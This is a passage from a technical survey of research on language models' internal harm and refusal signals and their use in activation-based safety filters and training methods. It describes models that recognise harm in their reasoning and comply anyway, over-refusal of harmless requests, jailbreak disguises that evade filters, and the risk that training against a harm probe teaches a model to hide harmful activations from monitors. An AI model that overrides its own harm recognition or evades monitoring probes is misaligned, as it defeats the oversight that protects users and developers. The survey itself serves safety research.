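If the model had decided before it began to reason, the choice of reasoning chain wouldn't matter. If instead every answer after one chain scored 0 and every answer after another scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the prompt as a whole and zero within each chain. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the average standard deviation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the answer.

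Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts for which the reasoning seemed decisive and had two of the models continue from successively later sentences, ten times from each. The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence in the DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B, but became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

For one request about identity theft, the Llama-based model always refused after an opening in which it noted that someone was asking about the crime. After an opening in which it set out to work out the method itself, compliance averaged 0.98. Both openings named the crime, so awareness of the topic doesn't explain the difference. The Qwen-based model showed a similar pattern, with compliance averaging 0.13 after the first opening and 1.00 after the second. The wording doesn't affect compliance in a simple way, though. After a third opening, in which the Llama-based model also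 took on the task itself, compliance averaged only 0.18.

This seems to contradict the refusal cliff, because Yin and colleagues studied the same Llama-based model and found the drop at the end of its reasoning. The two results may describe different stages of one process. The first sentence could steer the rest of the reasoning toward refusal or compliance, and the attention heads at the closing markers could then turn that reasoning into an answer. Disabling those heads would then change the outcome even if the text had made it predictable much earlier. The prompts also differ, since Yamaguchi and colleagues chose ones that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with.

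Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the internal drop at the start of the reasoning in *First Token Matters*. They compared three DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the assistants. The two models in each pair had partly similar refusal scores while reading harmful prompts. The gap widened at the first token they wrote, by 189% of the average size of the scores in the Llama pair, 100% in the Qwen 14B pair and 20% in the Qwen 7B pair.

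Refusal scores at the first token are not quite comparable between ordinary assistants and reasoning models, because an ordinary assistant's first token often begins a refusal, while a reasoning model's begins its reasoning. The DeepSeek models usually started with a word such as "Okay", even when they eventually refused. A low refusal score at that point might mean only that the model was not about to open with a refusal.

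The first token of the reasoning seems to influence whether the answer is harmful. When the researchers made the reasoning start with a single safety-related word, harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction at that token had a similar effect. Some of the improvement may come from general caution, because a longer opening phrase about safety also raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama-based model.

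Written reasoning can also preserve a decision after its internal cause is removed. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the Llama-based model away from refusing requests it normally refused. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning and 70% when they removed it, so the reasoning was helping to maintain the refusal. The figure rose to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. After the steering stopped, the new reasoning alone preserved 48% of that effect. A filter or intervention that acts only on activations could therefore miss the written reasoning's influence on the answer.

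When Reblitz-Richardson supplied part of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the model refused 7 of 7 harmless requests and complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests it had previously refused (5 of 10 in a repeat). The model's internal refusal score also fell as the supplied argument for compliance grew stronger. This is weak evidence that the argument acted through the refusal direction, because scores along about one in five random directions moved at least as far.

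### Admitting the harm or explaining it away

If a model writes in its reasoning that a request is harmful and then complies, recognition has failed to produce a refusal. If it instead argues that the request is acceptable before complying, its refusals might still depend on recognition, and the failure would lie in its judgement of the request.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sentences of 1,018 chains of thought into 16 categories. The chains all contain harmful reasoning and come from four open-weight reasoning models. Five categories are especially relevant here. The example sentences below are invented and concern a request to write an appeal for a charity that doesn't exist.

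| Category | Invented sentence from the reasoning | Treatment of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | "This is fraud and I should decline, but I'll write it anyway." | admits it and overrides it |
| Performative safety | "Fake appeals are illegal. Now for the opening line." | admits it as a disclaimer |
| Constraint reframing | "An appeal is only persuasive writing, so the rule on fraud doesn't apply." | denies that the rule applies |
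| Intent rationalisation | "The user probably needs this for staff training." | assumes a harmless purpose |
| Risk acknowledgement | "Donors could lose money." | admits it without a decision |

Refusal suppression is the most direct written evidence that a model can recognise harm and still help. Constraint reframing is more ambiguous. A model that argues that a rule doesn't prevent it from helping has at least recognised that the rule might apply, and the argument could be a justification for a decision it had already made.

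Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before each chain's first sentence that carried out part of the harmful task, such as planning its steps. In 70% of the chains that reached this point, those five sentences neither raised a safety concern nor disabled or argued around one. Sentences that disabled or argued around a concern came just before the harmful work in about 25% of chains from the DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B.

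These models may have recognised the harm despite the 70% figure. The chains average 56 sentences, so an admission could have come before the five-sentence window, and a model can represent harm internally without writing about it. The sample also excludes chains that the original annotators labelled safe, so it can't be used to measure how often admitting harm leads to a refusal.

Some of the categories depend on what happens later. Kakkar and colleagues label a statement that something is illegal as risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows and as performative safety if harmful help follows. These labels help describe a failure, but they can't be used as independent predictors of one.

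Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned most of the labels. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences from 13 chains and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other). Kakkar and colleagues checked the automatic labels by comparing how often each category appeared in the human and automatic sets. The frequencies were close, but this doesn't show that a person and the model would label the same sentence the same way.

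Kakkar and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could identify the categories from the reasoning models' activations, averaged over each sentence. The probes achieved a macro F1 score, which weights every category equally, above 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from others, but 0.46 to 0.50 when distinguishing all 16 categories. A small language model fine-tuned to classify the sentences scored 0.64. These probes are therefore much better at detecting harmful reasoning than at telling whether a model is overriding a concern, arguing around it or merely mentioning it.

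## Using the harm signal to filter content

A language model can comply with a request even when its activations signal that the request, or its own partial reply, is harmful. A separate program can read those activations and stop the reply, whether or not the harm signal influences what the model writes.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* distinguishes build-time methods such as safety training, which change the model before anyone uses it, from run-time methods, which monitor it in use. Most run-time filters are guard models such as Llama Guard, which are separate language models that read prompts and replies as text. A guard model can screen text from any source, but its operator has to run a second language model. A filter based on activations mostly reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway.

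### From activations to a decision

The filter records activations at chosen layers and tokens while the model runs and converts them into a score $z$, often with a linear probe. If $z$ is above a threshold $c$, the filter blocks the request, cuts off the reply, or escalates the conversation to a slower and more accurate check.

A lower threshold catches more harmful content and also stops more harmless content. One way to set it is to start from the number of false alarms that seems acceptable. The developer runs the filter on a large sample of ordinary conversations and picks $c$ so that, for example,

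$$P(z > c \mid \text{ordinary conversation}) = 0.001.$$

The filter then flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic, as long as the sample resembles real use. (Tsatsos found that a probe's threshold can fail badly on a new collection of prompts.)

Even this rate produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon and the filter catches 98% of those. Among ten million conversations, it would catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. This is a good reason to escalate a flagged conversation before blocking it.

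### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a filter, Latent Guard, that uses the harm signal at the last instruction token. It classifies a prompt by whether the activation at that token falls in the cluster of harmful instructions the model refused or the cluster of harmless ones it answered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter could cut off the model's response if the prompt looks unsafe.

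Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that had succeeded in jailbreaking the model, harmless instructions it had refused, and plainly worded harmful instructions it had answered. The jailbreak prompts used added strings of characters, persuasion or prompt templates. For persuasive prompts on Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. These prompts are all harmful, so accuracy here is the share caught, and Latent Guard missed a quarter of them. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on this test, so the results for harmless instructions matter too. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was also particularly effective on those.

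Latent Guard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 varies by jailbreak method. Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as comparable or better across methods and single out the persuasion result, so that result shouldn't be taken as typical. A filter that reads the harm signal only from the prompt would probably miss the reworded requests and the requests hidden in code from the *HARC* experiments, because they produced little or no harm signal in Llama before the reply began. Llama Guard has a different weakness, since it relies on its own training to recognise a disguise, but its performance doesn't depend on how well the protected model represents harm.

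Latent Guard can identify over-refusals, where the model declines a harmless request, but a filter can't correct them because there is nothing to block. To get an answer, the operator would need another step, such as steering the model away from refusal.

Latent Guard should also keep working on a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, because harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harm signal at the last instruction token. This would help companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers. A filter that uses activations at the end of the prompt would probably need refitting, because Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning substantially rotated the harm direction there.

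### A comparison with guard models built from the same models

Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 often start from different models, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between them comes from using activations or from the underlying model. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Safety From Within* by building their filter, SIREN, on the same general-purpose models that underlie Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

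SIREN averages the activations over all the tokens in a text and trains a linear probe on each layer. The training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them towards zero, and SIREN keeps only the parts of the activation with the largest remaining weights. It then multiplies each layer's contribution by

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer therefore gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small neural network combines everything into a verdict. These are the average F1 scores on seven test sets:

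| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The comparison favours SIREN in one respect. Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven collections but used the guard models as released, so SIREN could learn how harmful and harmless content are labelled in each collection. Both versions of Qwen3Guard still beat SIREN on two of the seven.

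The Think benchmark is a better test because SIREN wasn't trained on it. It contains reasoning from three other models in response to harmful prompts, in which people marked safety violations. SIREN beat the guard models on the reasoning from all three. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B beat them by an average of 11.2 points. The smallest Llama Guard fell to about chance.

SIREN can also score a text as it grows by averaging the activations up to the latest token. On Think, it caught more harmful reasoning than a version of Qwen3Guard designed for this, whether the researchers checked at the end of the harmful passage or up to 256 tokens later. SIREN tended to do better at this with smaller underlying models than with larger ones.

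Combining layers seems to improve performance. For Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes used layers in the middle of the network and scored about 79, roughly 8 points below the full system. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN, because it has to generate its verdict as text.

In the Think test, though, the activations come from the model SIREN is built on as it processes text that another model wrote. The result shows that one model's activations can reveal harm in another's reasoning, but not whether the model that wrote the text had a harm signal of its own.

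### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, Anthropic, January 2026) describes a system that does read the activations of the model it protects. The system is narrower than SIREN because it screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Constitutional" refers to the written rules about harmful and harmless content from which Anthropic generates training examples.

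At each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score, $z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges between a user and the model, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is finished. Scoring each token separately would also make the filter jumpy, since one token with an unusually high score could stop a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens during training:

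$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 20, the average is about −0.6, which still counts as harmless. (The scores in this example and the next are invented.) When the probe is in use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

The other difficulty is that a harmful reply may start harmlessly. Two replies can share the same innocent opening and then diverge, so that one gets the label "harmful" and the other "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

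$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 1$. Suppose a harmful reply has smoothed scores of −3, −3, −2 and 2 at four successive points. The last point gets about 97% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless reply, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, which makes a confident false alarm costly. That is appropriate for a filter that stops a reply the first time its score crosses the threshold.

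The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, it needs

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token, because each number requires one multiplication and one addition. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to extract weapons information. They set each filter's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of two text-reading classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it may be responding partly to a conversation's subject,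 a common fault in harm probes.

The probe's training labels came from another classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had fine-tuned to apply the written rules. The probe therefore learned to predict how those rules classify an exchange. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to make that prediction, but not that Claude itself recognizes the exchange as harmful.

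### The complete system and its results

The probe and the text-reading classifiers made less similar errors than the two text-reading classifiers did, so combining them helped. In the complete system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a first threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

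$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The first threshold can be low, because crossing it only triggers a second check. But exchanges that stay below it never reach the second classifier, so the system cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter records its decisions without necessarily acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges would have been blocked.

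Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
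| Last generation, separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two text-reading classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then text-reading classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The system saves a lot of computation because about 94.5% of traffic never reaches a second model. The improvement in false alarms is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their own version of the previous-generation system flagged only 0.073%. The two text-reading classifiers without a probe flagged less than the final system.

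The evidence for greater robustness is also weak. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for the two text-reading classifiers, they would be expected to find 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. Even at the last generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. In 1,736 hours of effort, nobody found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the final system, so the probe at least doesn't seem to have made the system much weaker.

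Such results also become outdated quickly, because attackers adapt. Anthropic ran further bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds weaknesses in these filters at least as well as all the bounty participants combined.

### Neurons and other internal monitors

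All of these filters need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most and what it contributes to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

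A neuron is therefore a reasonable first detector when there is no time to collect data. It may also be easier to inspect than a probe, because a person can read the passages that activate it. However, Shone and Dunlap selected the neurons partly from automated descriptions, which may miss some of what a neuron responds to.

Sparse autoencoder features offer a similar compromise. A 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that in a few situations they had advantages over raw activations for detecting bioweapon content. But according to the post, they also add a lot of complexity, and raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most.

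Anthropic has since built monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these monitors now run in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Anthropic is developing them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that check only what a model writes less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

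Lindsey is mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour by the model itself, while the weapons filter is meant to stop misuse by a person. The warning about reliability therefore doesn't apply directly to a probe that Anthropic has trained and calibrated for one kind of content. In both cases, Anthropic combines internal signals with other safeguards.

### A filter's block and a model's refusal

A refusal is written by the model, so it depends on the model's weights and can explain the problem or offer a safer alternative. A block comes from a program outside the model and may interrupt a reply in which the model was already helping. The two are easy to confuse because the user sees no answer in either case, and because Cunningham and colleagues use "refusal rate" for the share of traffic their filter stops.

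Researchers who test a product through its public interface can easily mistake the filter's blocks for the model's refusals. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests and a filter stops 35 of those answers. The product appears to refuse 95% of the requests, although the model itself refuses only 60%. If the filter reads the harm signal, the product's behaviour will follow that signal more closely than the model's own refusals do. A high correlation between recognition and apparent refusal could then reflect a rule the company wrote into the filter. To find out whether the model's recognition controls its refusal, researchers need to separate blocks from refusals or switch the filter off.

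Combining a model's refusals with a filter helps most if the two fail on different requests. The post on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives this as a reason to add classifiers to methods such as fine-tuning and system prompts. If a model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter independently misses 2%, only 0.1% get through both. But if the model also answers every request that the filter misses, 2% get through. A disguise that hides the harm from the model could cause this overlap when the filter relies on the model's own harm signal. A filter that also checks the reply has another chance to catch the request, since in the *HARC* experiments the signal often rose once the model had started writing.

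Developers lose control over the filter when they publish a model's weights. A company can filter every request sent to its own servers, but people who download the weights run the model themselves and can leave the filter out. The developer could publish a probe with the model, but users would still have to choose to run it, and anyone trying to evade it could study it in private.

An open-weight model's refusals come with the download because they are part of the weights, but training on a few hundred harmful examples can remove most of them. Companies that host these models can add their own filters, such as SIREN, which was designed to work without changing the model. When someone runs the model themselves without a filter, the only protection is whatever the developer trained into the weights to connect recognizing harm with refusing.

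## Training refusal to follow recognition

Ordinary safety training shows a model examples of refusals but doesn't specify what inside the model will trigger them. Some researchers have tried to make refusal depend on the model's own harm signal. Their methods change the model's activations, which a filter doesn't do, and go further than Yin and colleagues, who used a drop in the refusal score only to choose training examples.

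### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Adding a refusal direction usually makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoided this by adding the direction only when the prompt meets a condition. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The refusal vector $v$ comes from contrasting 100 ordinary instructions followed by the opening of a refusal with the same instructions followed by the opening of a helpful answer. Because the instructions are the same, this vector can't capture the harmfulness of a request, whereas the direction that Arditi and colleagues computed could. The condition vector $c$ comes from contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with instructions from Alpaca.

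While the model reads a prompt, a program compares the activation $h$ at one layer with $c$ and decides whether to steer. Leaving out a non-linear step that Lee and colleagues add in practice, the rule is

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|h^{\top}c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} > \theta,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, which can be applied at different layers from the check. A search over the training prompts picks the layer for the check, the threshold $\theta$, and whether steering starts above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, steering starts when the similarity is below 0.048. Harmful prompts therefore don't need to have a higher similarity to the condition vector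 than harmless ones, as long as the vector separates the two groups.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. For five of the models, the figures below show the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always added | Refusal vector added on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
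| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

Hermes 2 Pro normally refuses about a fifth of the harmful prompts, yet its activations at layer 7 contain enough information to pick out most of them. Some of that information may be about wording rather than harm. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and Lee and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that contain alarming words. Useful thresholds also varied widely between models, from between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro to between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harm condition in Zephyr.

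In CAST, the program, not the model, makes refusal depend on the harm signal. The program can tie refusal to any other condition, and Lee and colleagues also used it to make models refuse every prompt that wasn't about a chosen subject, such as legal opinions. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the program out, as they can with a filter. CAST also checks its condition only once, on the prompt, so it would miss a harm signal that appears only while the model is writing. *AlphaSteer* (2025), a later steering method, replaces the on-off switch with a null-space constraint, which keeps the added vector close to zero for harmless prompts.

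### The HARC loss

Some disguises suppress only the harmfulness signal or only the refusal signal before the model replies. *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, tries to train the two signals to rise together, on the reasoning that a disguise would then have to suppress both to succeed.

The method measures each signal as a cosine similarity. The harm score $p_{\text{harm}}$ compares the activation at the last instruction token with the harm direction, and the refusal score $p_{\text{ref}}$ compares the activation at a template token with the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

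$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. For a harmless prompt it is

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; p_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is a hinge loss. Each term falls to zero once its score is on the right side of the limit, and then no longer affects training.

Suppose that a harmful prompt has a strong harm score of 0.6 and a weak refusal score of 0.1 (both invented). This is the pattern that persona disguises produced in Llama. The loss is

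$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - 0.6) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - 0.1) = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4.$$

All of the loss comes from the refusal term, so training raises the refusal score without changing the harm score. If a harmless prompt had the same two scores, its loss would be 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and training would lower both scores.

The method applies the same loss to the reply, using the average activation over the first 32 tokens and the harm and refusal directions for replies. Two more terms complete the total:

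$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + L_{\text{text}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is ordinary refusal training, which makes the model more likely to write a refusal after a harmful prompt. $L_{\text{KL}}$ protects the model's abilities. At each token of the answers to harmless prompts, it compares the original model's probabilities for the next word, $p_0(w)$, with those of the model in training, $p(w)$:

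$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)}.$$

This term is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. It has ten times the weight of the other terms because the researchers think ability is the easiest thing to damage in fine-tuning.

Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights, equal in number to about 1% of the original weights in Llama-3.1-8B. It applies the hinge losses to at most four layers at a time, mainly layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. A formula picks layers where the harm and refusal directions clearly differ from each other, but each is similar in the prompt and the reply. Because training changes the activations, the method recomputes the directions every 200 steps and blends 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one.

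### Results on Llama and Qwen

The researchers compared HARC with five other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusal training uses the same data as HARC but only $L_{\text{text}}$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Circuit Breakers and RepBend change a model's activations on harmful content, but more broadly than HARC does.

Each cell in the table gives the Llama figure, then the Qwen figure. The harmfulness score is an average over four kinds of jailbreak, over-refusal is the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, and ability is an average over five benchmarks.

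| Method | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 / 0.632 | 0.109 / 0.091 | 0.668 / 0.714 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 / 0.257 | 0.239 / 0.339 | 0.647 / 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 / 0.324 | 0.488 / 0.165 | 0.645 / 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 0.113 / 0.057 | 0.666 / 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 / 0.019 | 0.878 / 1.000 | 0.551 / 0.462 |
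| CAST | 0.355 / 0.589 | 0.283 / 0.126 | 0.559 / 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 0.035 / 0.026 | 0.670 / 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 / 0.260 | 0.100 / 0.057 | 0.660 / 0.711 |

HARC reduced harmfulness almost fivefold in both models. The trained models over-refused less on XSTest than the originals and lost no average ability. DPO and RepBend did better against jailbreaks in Llama but also refused many more harmless prompts. In Qwen, RepBend refused every harmless XSTest prompt. On a second over-refusal test, HARC's rate rose slightly in Llama, from 0.074 to 0.081, and fell in Qwen, from 0.094 to 0.042.

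The harmfulness figures that *HARC* calls attack success rates are average ratings, according to its appendix. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Llama's original score of 0.430 corresponds to an average rating of 2.7 and does not mean that 43% of attacks succeeded.

The CAST row is not a fair test of CAST. The appendix describes a single refusal vector, which the researchers added at fixed layers and with a fixed strength, and mentions no condition vector. Without a condition, the refusal vector steers the model toward refusal on every prompt, which CAST was designed to avoid. This could explain the high over-refusal in Llama.

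The method also worked on larger models, lowering the harmfulness score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-72B. Over-refusal increased this time, most in Qwen, where the rate on the second test rose from 0.027 to 0.148.

### Raising two signals or connecting them

The name suggests that HARC couples refusal to harm, but its loss is a sum of two separate terms. As long as $p_{\text{ref}}$ is below the margin on a harmful prompt,

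$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{harmful}}}{\partial p_{\text{ref}}} = -1,$$

whatever the value of $p_{\text{harm}}$. The training pushes the refusal score up because the dataset labels the prompt harmful, whether or not the model registers the harm. A model that produced each signal from the wording of the prompt, with no link between them, could bring this loss to zero.

A loss that did connect them might include a term such as $\max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}} - p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises any prompt on which harm outruns refusal, whatever its label. (This is only an illustration. It would also make the model refuse any harmless prompt with a falsely high harm score.)

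Training might still make refusal depend on recognition of harm, even though the loss doesn't require it. The harm signal forms at the last instruction token, before the template tokens where the refusal signal forms, so using it may be the easiest way for the model to reduce the loss. The results for disguised requests offer some support for this. In Llama, persona and reworded requests each had one strong signal and one weak one before training. After HARC, both signals were nearly as strong for these requests as for undisguised harmful ones.

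The researchers also found that the harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. This might reflect a closer connection between recognition and refusal, but the larger overlap also makes steering a weaker test of whether one signal drives the other. A better test, which *HARC* does not report, would be to lower the harm signal in the trained model and see whether refusals fall by more than they do in the original model.

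The researchers measured what each part of the loss contributes. The harmfulness averages in this test cover only three of the four kinds of jailbreak, so they differ from those in the main comparison.

| Terms in the loss | Harmfulness, Llama / Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 / 0.631 | 0.109 / 0.091 |
| Refusal text | 0.180 / 0.312 | 0.239 / 0.339 |
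| Refusal text and ability | 0.233 / 0.400 | 0.065 / 0.096 |
| Both, plus hinge loss on the prompt | 0.120 / 0.147 | 0.039 / 0.057 |
| Both, plus hinge loss on the reply | 0.113 / 0.217 | 0.078 / 0.104 |
| All four | 0.120 / 0.173 | 0.035 / 0.026 |

Refusal text and the ability term, neither of which uses the two directions, account for about 70% of the full method's improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The hinge losses add substantially to that improvement, so acting on the two directions seems to help. Compared with the prompt loss alone, using both hinge losses lowered over-refusal but was no better against jailbreaks, and was slightly worse against them in Qwen.

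The reply loss bears on whether a harm signal that rises while the model is writing can still lead to a refusal. With the reply loss and no prompt loss, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.233 to 0.113. Its score for requests hidden in code, where the signal appeared only during the reply, fell from 0.390 to 0.220. However, the training data pair each harmful prompt with a refusal, so the reply loss apparently acts on activations from refusals, not from harmful answers in progress. The researchers don't report whether the trained models broke off answers they had begun, so the improvement could come entirely from refusing at the start.

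### Disguises, fine-tuning and informed attackers

Requests hidden in code remained the hardest for HARC. Their harmfulness score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, while refusal training alone raised it to 0.455 and 0.505. Their activations also stayed close to those of harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that HARC strengthens a recognition signal the model already has but can't create one.

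Their more detailed explanation is that the loss has almost no effect on an activation at right angles to the two directions, because its gradient shrinks with the activation's component along them. The mathematics doesn't support this. For a score $p = \cos(h, v)$, the gradient with respect to the activation has length

$$\lVert \nabla_h\, p \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1-p^2}}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

which is largest when $h$ and $v$ are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained none of the test's code-disguised requests, so the loss never acted on them. What the model learned from ordinary harmful requests could spread to disguises that share some internal signal with them, but these shared very little. If that is right, adding such requests to the training data might help more than the researchers' account implies. They themselves suggest including them when computing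 the directions.

HARC is also easy to undo. After the researchers fine-tuned the protected Llama model on about 160 harmful examples, it returned to the original model's behaviour, roughly as quickly as a model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers kept some of its protection until about 400 examples. The researchers attribute the difference to HARC acting on only a few directions, which preserves the model's abilities but means an attacker has to reverse the change only in those directions.

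All of the jailbreaks in these tests were designed without HARC in mind. The researchers did not test attackers who know the method and aim at the trained layers or directions. Such attackers could look for disguises that leave no harm signal, since those already work best.

### The worry about training on a harm probe

HARC makes a model register more harm in harmful prompts. Another approach uses a harm probe to penalise the model when its *replies* register as harmful. This should make the model safer if it can lower the probe's score only by writing something harmless. But it might instead learn to write the same harmful text with activations the probe doesn't detect.

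The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 passage in which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Many safety researchers would rather keep probes out of training and use them as an independent check on the finished model. A model that had learned to evade the probe would pass that check even if it were unsafe.

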